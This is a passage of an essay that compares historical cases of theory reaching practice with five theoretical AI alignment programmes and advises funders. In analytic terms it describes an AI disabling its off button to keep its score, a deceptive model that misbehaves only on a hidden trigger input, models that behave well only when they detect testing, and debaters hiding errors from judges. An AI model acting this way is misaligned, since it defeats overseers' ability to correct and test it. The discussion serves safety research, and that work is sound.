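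Levins also suggested a check, which is to model the same problem in several ways and trust the results that survive. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". As a result that fails the check, he gives the proposition that faster-breeding species have smaller populations on average. He writes that it follows from a standard equation for population growth, but that deaths from an outside predator can reverse it. With those deaths included, the equation is

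rate of change of x = rx(K − x)/K − px

Here x is the population, r is how fast it breeds, K is the number its surroundings can support, and p is the rate at which the predator kills. The population settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a species with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with r = 0.5 settles at 800, so the faster-breeding species is now more numerous.

This check would have helped the rating agencies, because a second way of calculating the correlation gave a very different answer. It would not have saved the Tacoma bridge, because the elastic theory and the deflection theory both left out the twisting.

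Philosophers have argued about whether Levins's trade-off is unavoidable. Orzack and Sober criticised the idea in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993). According to *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022), they argued that in some cases a modeller cannot vary the three qualities independently. Levins replied that he never meant his three strategies to classify all models, and that his point was about the compromises people make when building models. This weaker claim is enough here, because choosing a theory doesn't require knowing whether a perfect one is logically possible.

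### Evidence from larger samples

Seventeen cases are very few, but there are much larger studies of how theory reaches practice. In the 1960s, US Defense Department teams compared 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment with their predecessors to find out which research had improved them. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) traces the improvements to 710 events, each a new idea and the work of testing it, and classifies 91 per cent of them as technology and 9 per cent as science. In 85 per cent of cases, somebody had brought a fundamental problem to whoever then solved it. Basic research aimed at a particular problem typically took nine years to reach a weapon, while research without such an aim could take 20 years or more. Ideas travelled largely through personal contact, which supports putting theorists beside the people who have the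 problem.

But the teams counted only work done since the Second World War. They acknowledged that engineers had used Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law far more often than all the recent discoveries the teams had identified. A rival study, TRACES, followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, as far back as the 1850s. It attributed about 70 per cent of the events to research with no practical mission. How much credit theory gets therefore depends heavily on how far back a study looks. This matters for safety because a theory that takes 50 years to become useful may come too late to prevent harm.

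Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance between research and invention in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on. Of the articles cited at least once, 80 per cent connected to some patent, usually in two to four steps. Mathematics was among the most distant fields. This suggests that mathematics usually reaches inventors through other people's research, so mathematicians who want to affect practice may need those people. But a chain of citations does not prove that the inventor needed the mathematics. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science were more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless.

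*The pivot penalty in research* (2025), another large study, is relevant to mathematicians who change fields. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues compared the journals cited in each of about 26 million papers with those the same researchers had cited before. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Papers closest to the researchers' earlier work were hits 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for those farthest from it.

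The anonymous *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) reviews this research. The reviewer praised the data but thought the research underexplored the benefits of changing direction, and suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Comparing journals also does not distinguish people who learn new methods for an old problem, like Ross, from people who take old methods to new problems, like Rashevsky.

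*Project Hindsight* reports that contributors were more likely than their professional colleagues to have stayed in the field they had trained in. But a significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people whom nobody at the time considered leading experts.

Theorists can also lose readers by filling their papers with equations. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations they had received by 2011. Each extra equation per page of the main text was associated with 28 per cent fewer citations overall and 35 per cent fewer from papers without much theory. At the overall rate, a paper with two equations per page would get about half as many citations as a similar paper with none. Equations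 in an appendix made no difference. Long papers full of equations did well with other theorists, who were also Rashevsky's main audience.

*Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater* (Gibbons 2012) reanalysed the figures and allowed the effect to differ between journals. In *The American Naturalist*, which prints more theory, citations seemed to rise with the number of equations. Gibbons added that biologists may be ignoring the theories rather than the equations, which could be sensible if most theories are wrong. Citation counts cannot show which explanation is right. Chitnis and Smith (2012), two epidemiologists, thought that readers should also make an effort to understand the theory. Moving equations to an appendix takes little effort and probably does no harm, but nobody has shown that it makes more people use a theory.

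### How far can we trust the comparison?

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so we cannot tell from 17 cases how much each one matters. Several also tend to occur together. Flutter theory, for example, described the failure, used measurable quantities, passed a demanding test and gave designers something to change, and we cannot rerun history with one of these missing. New rules often arrived along with new knowledge, as in the years around the 1852 Act, so it is even harder to say what caused an improvement.

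Hindsight also affects the choice of cases. People remember flutter theory because it worked and deflection theory because a bridge collapsed, but they forget most theories that had no effect. Suppose 200 theories for preventing disasters were proposed and 10 worked. If historians remember all 10 successes but only one failure in 20, they will record 10 successes and nine or ten failures, and theory will appear to work about half the time instead of one time in 20. *Project Hindsight* has the same weakness because its teams studied only successes. They acknowledged that the conditions they found would not guarantee success.

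Defenders of abstract theory reply that people forget failed experiments too. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the failure rate of theories as an argument for experiments, since experiments may fail just as often. Defenders add that a few successes, such as Turing's mathematical account of computing, may outweigh all the failures. But experimenters usually find out when an experiment has failed, so even a forgotten experiment has ruled something out for the people who did it, whereas Rashevsky could publish for decades without learning whether his theoretical cells resembled real ones.

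The historical record leaves out theories that people have forgotten, but a single remembered theory can still show that a condition isn't necessary. The ignition calculation was useful without a measured reaction rate, so a useful theory doesn't always need one. We can be less sure that a condition is necessary, because a forgotten theory might have helped without it.

A fairer test would start with a complete set of theories and follow all of them. Fawcett and Higginson did this with papers from 1998, but they counted citations, which are a poor measure of whether a theory made anyone safer. Historians could take every paper in the 1943 volume of Rashevsky's *Bulletin* and find out what people later did with each one. McCulloch and Pitts's paper on networks of neurons would count as one success among all the papers in that volume.

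## How do today's theoretical alignment programmes compare with the historical cases?

The conditions drawn from bridges, boilers and codes can also be applied to theories whose outcomes are still unknown. Five theoretical alignment programmes have produced enough work to compare with the historical cases: agent foundations, the Alignment Research Center's estimation methods, singular learning theory, guaranteed safe AI and debate.

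### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations want a general theory of what it is to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions, which would apply to any capable AI, however it was built. In *Our research agenda*, the small research group Dovetail argues for such a theory partly on the grounds that the conceptual arguments that AI may destroy humanity are too imprecise to show how to proceed safely. MIRI had argued earlier, in its own agenda, that some tasks are hard even to delegate without a theory. For example, someone who knows probability theory can ask a clever machine for a better approximation to it, while someone who doesn't can only ask for good ways to revise their confidence and can't tell whether the answer is right.

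The shutdown problem shows how this work proceeds. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing its job and none if somebody presses its off button, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Disabling the button loses the AI 1 point. Its expected score is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so an AI that maximises its expected score will disable the button. The obvious fix is to award 10 points for shutting down too. The AI then gets 10 points for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it. But suppose the button's wire is coming loose and mending it would lose the AI a tenth of a point. A working button doesn't raise the AI's expected score, so the AI lets the wire break. Soares and colleagues (2015) studied fixes of this kind in *Corrigibility* and found none that met all their requirements.

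The field's best-known positive result is about uncertainty in mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that sets prices for unproved claims, as a betting market would, and proves that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking a limited sum. If the algorithm kept charging 60 cents for a dollar bet on each of a series of claims, and only half of them were true, a trader could sell those bets for ever and gain an average of 10 cents on each. The price must therefore approach 50 cents. The algorithm is far too slow to use.

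In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, which is a judgement about speed and does not refute any theorem. Critics make the more basic objection that MIRI never showed that a safe AI requires this kind of theory. Language models learned to handle uncertainty without anyone giving them a theory of it. Defenders can reply that learning without a theory is the problem, because nobody knows what the models learned.

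The historical case closest to agent foundations is general equilibrium theory, where Arrow and Debreu also proved theorems about ideally rational agents that gave few predictions about real ones. The comparison favours agent foundations in one respect, because the shutdown problem describes a specific danger and general equilibrium theory was not about a danger. No experiment could refute the theorems of agent foundations, but experiments could undermine their relevance by showing that AI systems become more capable without coming to resemble agents that maximise anything.

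### Estimating behaviour without sampling it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on failures too rare for testers to see. People normally estimate a network's average output by running many random inputs through it and averaging the results. ARC wants to calculate the average from the weights instead.

A single unit's average output is easy to calculate without running the unit. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.29, and getting within 0.03 would take 10,000 runs.

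In later layers the sums affect each other and no longer follow exact bell curves. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this by tracking *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and discards those that become negligible in a wide network.

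Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with random weights, polynomial units and a fixed depth, their best method needs fewer operations than sampling to reach a small enough target error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with a more common type of unit, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

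The result on rare events matters most for safety. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30 per cent, using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs. Random sampling with that budget would almost always produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer describes how this might lead to a safe AI. Researchers would watch a model during training and record each piece of structure as it formed. They would use the record to improve their estimate of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. They need to watch the training because a finished network might be impossible to understand from its weights alone. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

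Winer acknowledges that ARC does not have a single non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and he writes that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". He also acknowledges that no one at ARC has worked out in detail what the model should be trained towards. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a set of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters and states that the field is not close to fully understanding them.

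### A public test of ARC's prediction

In 2026 ARC opened part of its programme to a public test. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited anyone to estimate the average output of random networks within a computing budget. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The first prize round used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one entrant started with an analytic method and then wrote a sampler that scored 23 times better. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the entries written with AI help, reports that one team reduced the error of an ARC-style method by 77 per cent, but the remaining error was still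 nearly eight times that of a carefully designed sampling scheme. The same team used an analytic calculation partway through the network to correct a sampled answer, which cut the sampler's error by about 18 per cent.

For the second round, AIcrowd made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. While that round was running, the entrant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that an estimator like ARC's was in about tenth place.

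These results count against ARC's prediction for deep, fairly narrow networks. They do not refute it, because ARC's theorem guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough for its depth, and a contest cannot establish what the best possible algorithm is. For the same reasons, the prediction is rather hard to refute. The broader conjecture is that for any kind of network, some analytic method can at least match sampling. A proof that sampling must outperform every analytic method for one kind of network would refute it.

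### Is a random network the right place to start?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he reports that his colleagues usually gave the full plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, much higher than his own estimate. His main worry is about which facts need explaining. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains this further. But if researchers may accept a pattern like this without explanation, they might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which is what they need to explain.

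An ARC researcher replied in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Researchers would accept facts without explanation only if they are about the outside data, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. This favours "Obama follows Barack" over "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The answer is clearer than what ARC had before, but nobody has tried it on a trained language model.

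In July 2026 a postdoctoral mathematician who was moving into AI safety published *ARC's research agenda*, an assessment for others considering the same move. The writer had applied unsuccessfully to work with ARC through a training scheme. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the essay under the forum's rule against AI-written text, but neither fact shows that its arguments are wrong.

The mathematician thought ARC's estimation work was real, well-posed mathematics, but saw no concrete proposal for the parts that would make an AI safe. One difficulty, taken from Matolcsi, is that a deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a particular enormous number. The chance of misbehaviour on any realistic set of inputs would then be practically zero, so even an accurate estimate of it would give no warning.

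Winer thinks researchers can safely learn about a model's inputs by sampling them, because nature has not been trained to fool anyone. The essay's own objection is that AI systems now write many of the inputs that other AI systems receive. The mathematician concedes that sampling still works on such data, but thinks it weakens ARC's hope of using the inputs to learn what people want. That is a fair point, though ARC has hardly started that part of the plan. The gap between random and trained networks seems more urgent, since every later step depends on closing it.

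The ignition calculation is the nearest historical case, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also had to estimate a catastrophe that nobody could test. They assumed the fastest reaction they thought possible, so most of their errors exaggerated the danger. ARC's method gives a best guess that is accurate for typical random networks, and its errors may overstate or understate the danger. A network trained to look safe is also very far from random, so the method may not be as accurate for it.

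### Singular learning theory

Two networks can do equally well on their training data but behave differently elsewhere. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the central difficulty in alignment. Developers shape a model's behaviour mostly by choosing its training data, so they need to know which of the possible solutions the data will produce.

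Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures how simple a solution is by the shape of the loss around it. In a network with a single weight w, whose best value is zero, a loss of w² stays below 0.0001 for weights between −0.01 and 0.01. A loss of w⁴ stays below 0.0001 for weights between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the range shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2) in the first case and ε^(1/4) in the second. The exponent is the *local learning coefficient*, λ. A low λ means that many settings of the weights do nearly as well as the best one, and in this sense the solution is simple.

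Watanabe's main formula is about Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs all possible settings of the weights against the evidence. After n examples, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 1.01 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 1.00 and a λ of 30. After 1,000 examples their values are about 1,079 and 1,207, so the learner favours the simple one although it is less accurate. It switches to the complicated one at about 20,000 examples, and by 100,000 the values are about 101,115 and 100,345. If the simple solution is "say what pleases the user" and the complicated one is "be honest", a developer can get the wrong model even with flawless training data.

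Researchers have looked for such switches in small networks. Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained networks to continue patterns of numbers. Some first learned a general method and later replaced it with one specialised to the patterns in their training data. Estimates of λ supported the explanation that these networks had exchanged a simpler solution for a more accurate one. Other teams have estimated λ while training small language models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the models learn in stages, starting with pairs of words, then longer phrases, then more complex structures such as matching brackets.

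These measurements come from real networks, though much smaller ones than those used commercially. They also rely on an analogy, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, because the formula is about Bayesian learning and developers train networks by gradient descent, which does not always find the weights that a Bayesian learner would prefer. If gradient descent regularly found solutions that the formula ranks low, the theory would lose most of its use for alignment. In addition, λ measures how complicated a solution is but not what it does, so an honest model and a dishonest one could have the same λ.

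Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer the objections that alignment may not require such deep understanding and that nobody may be able to get it. Part of their reply is that people could not expect to stay safe with earlier dangerous technologies if they had only a shallow, empirical understanding of them. Boilers are a counterexample, since inspectors made them much safer with pressure tests and a simple stress formula. Hanford fits the argument better, because engineers there had an empirical margin but needed nuclear physics to find out what had used it up.

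Murfet, who co-wrote the paper, had compared the theory to thermodynamics, which is still the closest historical case. In both, a few overall quantities describe a system with too many parts to track individually. But Carnot's formula had no term for the boiler's metal, whereas λ describes the trained network itself. A theory of λ therefore deals more directly with what can fail than Carnot's did, though somebody still has to find out which solution is the dangerous one.

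### Guaranteed safe AI

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want proofs about what an AI system will do to the world. They need a mathematical description of the system's surroundings (a *world model*), a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

Suppose a neural network controls the drain of a water tank 10 metres tall. In the world model, at most 2 metres of water flow in each hour. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The verifier checks that whenever the water is above 8 metres, the network lets out at least as much as comes in. Water at 8 metres or below then cannot pass 10 metres within an hour, and water above 8 metres cannot rise. This check does not depend on how the network works or who trained it. But if a storm brings in 3 metres in an hour, a tank filled to 8 metres can overflow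 even though the proof is correct, because the proof only covers inflows of up to 2 metres an hour.

David Dalrymple made the case for this approach at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). He argued that tests are too unreliable to certify AI systems, because these systems can find situations outside human experience. He pointed to programs that play the board game Go better than any human but lose to an amateur who has learned one odd trick. He also noted that people can already prove things about networks with more than 100 million parameters. Such proofs usually concern narrow properties, for example that slightly altering a picture will not change the label the network gives it. Dalrymple accepted that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible. He proposed instead that AI design solutions to particular problems and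 that people then certify those solutions.

ARIA put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explains why that changed. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software, and will end in late 2027.

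In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a note on Dalrymple's document, the area's remit continues in full and the change affected no active funding. The change of purpose that Ammann describes therefore matters more than the reorganisation. Proofs about AI-written software would be valuable, but they do not show that the AI itself has good aims. ARIA also lists 15 smaller grants of up to £500,000 each, including ones for Dovetail, Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory and Murfet's work on singular learning theory.

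Most critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or society good enough for a proof to hold in the world. Steve Omohundro, who supports the approach, replies that how accurate a model must be depends on the adversary. A rough model may be enough against an ordinary human, but a powerful AI will search for the model's weaknesses and exploit them. He points out that engineers already work with stacks of models. For example, a chip designer's logic diagram rests on a layout, which rests on the physics of the material.

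His example shows where the approach is promising. Engineers design chips so that physical effects don't disturb the logic, and they can design other machines to match a model too, but nobody can redesign a society that way. Ammann's programme allows for some of this uncertainty, since its models can include ranges of probabilities as well as single values, and its monitors would compare what happens with what the model permits. But people still have to anticipate the storm to include it in the model, just as the designers of Castle Bravo needed to anticipate the effect of lithium-7.

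The proofs about seL4 and CompCert are the nearest historical case. They closely resemble ARIA's work on software but not its original ambition, because seL4's specification describes a computer's memory and the gatekeeper's would have to describe harm to people. Attackers could test either version of ARIA's programme in the same way as seL4, by trying to break certified systems. If they succeeded about as often as they do with ordinary systems, the certificates would be of little use.

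### Debate

Guaranteed safe AI replaces human judgement with proof where possible. Researchers in *scalable oversight* instead try to extend human judgement so people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. In debate, the best-developed proposal, two AIs argue for different answers and a human decides which one won.

Suppose an AI has added up 1,024 invoices, a human has time to read only one, and a second AI says the total is wrong. The first AI must state a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the second picks the one it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds a single invoice is left for the human to check. If the total was wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong at every step, so the second AI will win if it always picks a wrong one. If the total was right, the first AI can win by giving correct subtotals throughout.

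Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, generalised this with complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. A judge who can do only a reasonable amount of work can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, using a written answer from one untrusted adviser. If the judge instead hears two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

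The theorem requires perfect play and a judge who is always right about the last small step. Barnes and Christiano described a further problem in 2020. The challenger may know from the bank balance that the total is wrong but have no way to tell which half of the pile contains the error. If it has to guess at each of the ten steps, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false invoice. A dishonest debater could deliberately build an argument whose error is this hard to locate, and the honest debater would lose despite being right.

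Theorists have since narrowed the gap. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), they had one debater assign probabilities to the steps of the other's argument, so that it does not have to find the flaw. The honest side can then win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Nobody knows how many important questions meet that condition.

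In the first experiment, a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 per cent without help to 88 per cent, and AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for instance by generating several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate. The result supports the theory, because greater persuasiveness might have helped the debaters defending wrong answers just as much.

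In these tests the debaters had information that the judges lacked, and could quote it. Supervising them is easier than supervising an AI that simply reasons better than its judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also covers mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat having a single AI argue for an assigned answer, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge already had all the information. If judges became less accurate as the debaters grew more capable, that would count heavily against the programme.

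Debate and much of modern cryptography both come from the theory of interactive proofs, so cryptography is the nearest historical case. The main difference is that a computer follows a cryptographic protocol's checking procedure exactly, while the judge of a debate may be a person who is tired, biased or charmed by a debater. The theorems about debate assume that this person judges reliably.

### Which conditions do they meet?

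| Programme | Is the failure in its equations? | Can people measure what goes into it? | Could a cheap test prove it wrong? | What could developers change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Yes, for ideal agents | Not in a real AI | Hardly | Nothing yet |
| ARC's estimation | Only once somebody defines a catastrophe | Yes in random networks, not yet in trained ones | Yes | The target of training |
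| Singular learning theory | Only if somebody knows which solution is bad | Roughly, with estimates of λ | Yes, in small networks | The training data |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Only if the world model includes it | Yes for machines, hardly for societies | Yes, by attacking certified systems | The controller and its limits |
| Debate | Yes, a false answer that wins | Yes, where somebody knows the right answer | Yes | The rules of the debate |

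None of the five programmes has yet calculated when a real system would fail and then confirmed the figure by experiment, as Theodorsen did for flutter. ARC's estimates of rare events are the closest in form, but the events were arbitrary outputs of untrained networks.

Theorists and experimenters work together in four of the programmes. ARC's researchers test their own theorems, and the researchers studying λ and those studying debate train networks to check their ideas. ARIA pays teams to apply its tools to real systems. Agent foundations is the exception, mainly because researchers haven't agreed on what to measure.

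Only ARIA explicitly includes institutions in its research. Nora Ammann asks how a regulator could trust a certificate that someone else produced, and how the public could influence what counts as an acceptable risk. No theorist can maintain a developer's safety margins. Developers could use a low estimate from ARC's method or a certificate from ARIA's tools to justify less testing, as bridge designers used deflection theory to justify using less steel.

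## Which theoretical alignment work should come first?

Funders have to choose among these programmes before there is evidence that any of them can make an AI system safer. They also have to decide how much to spend on theory overall, a question alignment researchers were already arguing about in 2022.

### Experiments or theory?

In 2022 advocates of experiments argued that most of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover would be empirical. Their best argument is that errors build up over a chain of reasoning. If each of 20 steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Experiments let people find a wrong step before they build on it. Without new evidence, clever people tend to divide into rival schools that argue for generations, as astronomers did before the telescope. The advocates therefore wanted researchers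 to deliberately produce faults such as deception in weak models, study them and build theories from the results.

Critics replied that experiments done in the name of alignment had mostly made AI more capable. In 2023 defenders of mathematical work added that it was cheap and neglected, and that many of the people who could do it were less suited to machine learning experiments. Their best argument was that methods developed on today's language models may fail on much stronger systems, while a general theory might still apply.

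A theory applies to a stronger system only if its assumptions still hold there, as the xenon formula's assumptions did when it was carried over from Oak Ridge to Hanford. Alignment theorists would have to say what stays the same as an AI grows more capable, and experimenters would have to check this on models of different sizes. So the best arguments on the two sides are compatible, and both favour theories of how behaviour carries over from situations people can test to situations they can't.

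Recent developments have helped both sides. Carlsmith (2025) observed in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that experimental alignment research looks much like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and turned to problems where it could test by experiment whether it was making progress.

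Resolution made a strong case for theory when it launched in June 2026. It argued that AI companies mostly react to faults, so nobody knows when their methods will stop working. A theory could give people reasons to expect good behaviour before they train a superintelligence. Resolution is backing several approaches and says all of them could fail. It also acknowledges that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how developers build the most advanced models.

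The claim that theory is cheap and neglected has weakened since 2023. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organisation will get $108 million, and a further $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, so the full grant comes to between $2 million and $4 million per person. Much of that may go on computing, because Resolution wants AI agents to do a large part of the research. Theory that mathematicians do without much computing is still cheap.

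### Four questions for a funder

The historical conditions suggest four questions that a funder can ask about any proposal:

- Which failure does this theory describe?
- What number will it predict within a year?
- Who will test it?
- What would a designer do differently?

Suppose a mathematician asks for $500,000 and a year to develop "a geometric theory of stable values". The funder asks which failure the theory would address. The mathematician picks a case where developers train a model to stop lying under pressure, then train it further to write code, and the lying comes back. Nobody knows how often further training would undo the corrections that AI agents found for ten faults in 2026. Chen and colleagues did not test whether those corrections survive long reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks.

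Next, the funder asks for a number. In the mathematician's theory, a correction fades with further training:

share of the correction left = e^(−kn)

Here n is further training, in thousands of steps, and k is a rate that the mathematician can calculate from the corrected model before that training starts. Suppose the model lied in 40 per cent of test conversations before the correction and 10 per cent afterwards. If k is 0.05 and n is 10, about 61 per cent of the improvement will be left, and the model should lie in about 22 per cent of conversations.

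The mathematician has to publish this figure before the test, and the figure has to be more accurate than a simple empirical rule, such as assuming that every correction fades at the average rate of those already measured. If the rule is just as accurate, developers don't need the theory.

A separate team should run the test, preferably one that gains nothing if the theory succeeds. Tests like this have become fairly cheap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report that each of their AI agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training hardware, and that they paid human researchers $150 an hour. The team could therefore repeat the test on all ten faults. A theory no better than the simple rule would have an even chance of coming closer on each fault, and would come closer on nine or more of the ten only about once in 93 attempts.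 The evidence would be somewhat weaker than this suggests, because Chen and colleagues found their corrections for the ten faults on only five small models, and results from the same model may share errors.

Finally, the funder asks what a developer would do with the result. The mathematician answers that if k is high, the developer could repeat the correction after the coding training or choose another correction with a lower k. This is a good answer. The funder should have been much more doubtful if the mathematician had said only that developers would understand values better.

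The proposal does well on all four questions, but deflection theory would also have done well in 1938 if the questions had been about traffic bending a bridge. The funder should therefore add a condition that nobody drops the final safety tests because of the theory until someone has checked it on larger models and after longer training. Even then, the theory would not cover faults that nobody has a test for, or a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

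Some useful theories, such as Ross's mosquito threshold and Goldwasser and Micali's definition of security, would do badly on the second question. A funder can accept a prediction that gives a direction instead of a number, such as which of two corrections will last longer, or a proof that some design can't work. Either way, the theorist should still be able to say what result would show the theory is wrong or irrelevant.

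### How much should go to long-range work?

Agent foundations does poorly on these questions today, but a funder might still want to reserve some money for it. Machine learning researchers now study several problems that theorists identified years earlier, and superintelligent systems may have problems that don't appear in current models.

The size of the reserve depends mostly on how much time there is. Let p be the chance that there will be enough time for long-range work to matter. Assume that each doubling of spending on either kind of work adds the same benefit, and that near-term work is useful however much time there is. The best share of the theory budget for long-range work is then

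share = p / (1 + p)

If p is 20 per cent, long-range work gets about 17 per cent of the budget. If long-range theories are also half as likely to be useful as near-term ones, its share falls to about 9 per cent. On these assumptions, even a funder certain of having enough time would give long-range work only half the budget.

The inputs are guesses, and a funder who thinks near-term theory is useless will get a very different answer. But the calculation shows why a fairly small chance of having enough time can justify reserving perhaps a tenth to a sixth of the budget. For work funded from the reserve, it makes sense to drop the requirement to produce a number within a year but still ask researchers which failure their theory describes. McCulloch and Pitts could not have named one, but the question is reasonable for a safety funder, which, unlike a university, is trying to prevent a particular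 kind of harm.

### What changes when proofs are cheap?

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Nine days after the proof's release, Halberstadt (2026) argued in *Why I support prosaic alignment* that if humanity survives without slowing AI down, it will probably be because somebody asked a descendant of today's models to solve alignment. In this view, theorists should now break alignment down into mathematical questions to give to AI, although Halberstadt adds that future models may also be good at breaking it down.

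Faster proving can save a project at most the time it would have spent on proofs. Suppose a theorist spends four months finding the right definitions, four months proving theorems about them and four months testing whether they describe real models. If AI makes the proving a hundred times faster, the project takes just over eight months instead of twelve. To shorten it much further, the theorist also needs help with the definitions and the tests.

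Scientists in other fields are already reporting something like this. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Alignment may have less of a backlog, because most of its experiments can be run on computers, many of them by AI agents.

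Deciding what the experiments should measure is harder. When Chen and colleagues' agents improved a model's score on only one benchmark (a standard test), the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The main runs used three to five benchmarks for each fault, so the agents' success depended partly on a good choice of tests. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) thinks that specifying what to measure matters more when experiments are easy to run. He expects this conceptual work to be harder to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress. He also warns that training models to score well on the best available measure of alignment could produce worse models than following a sensible training process.

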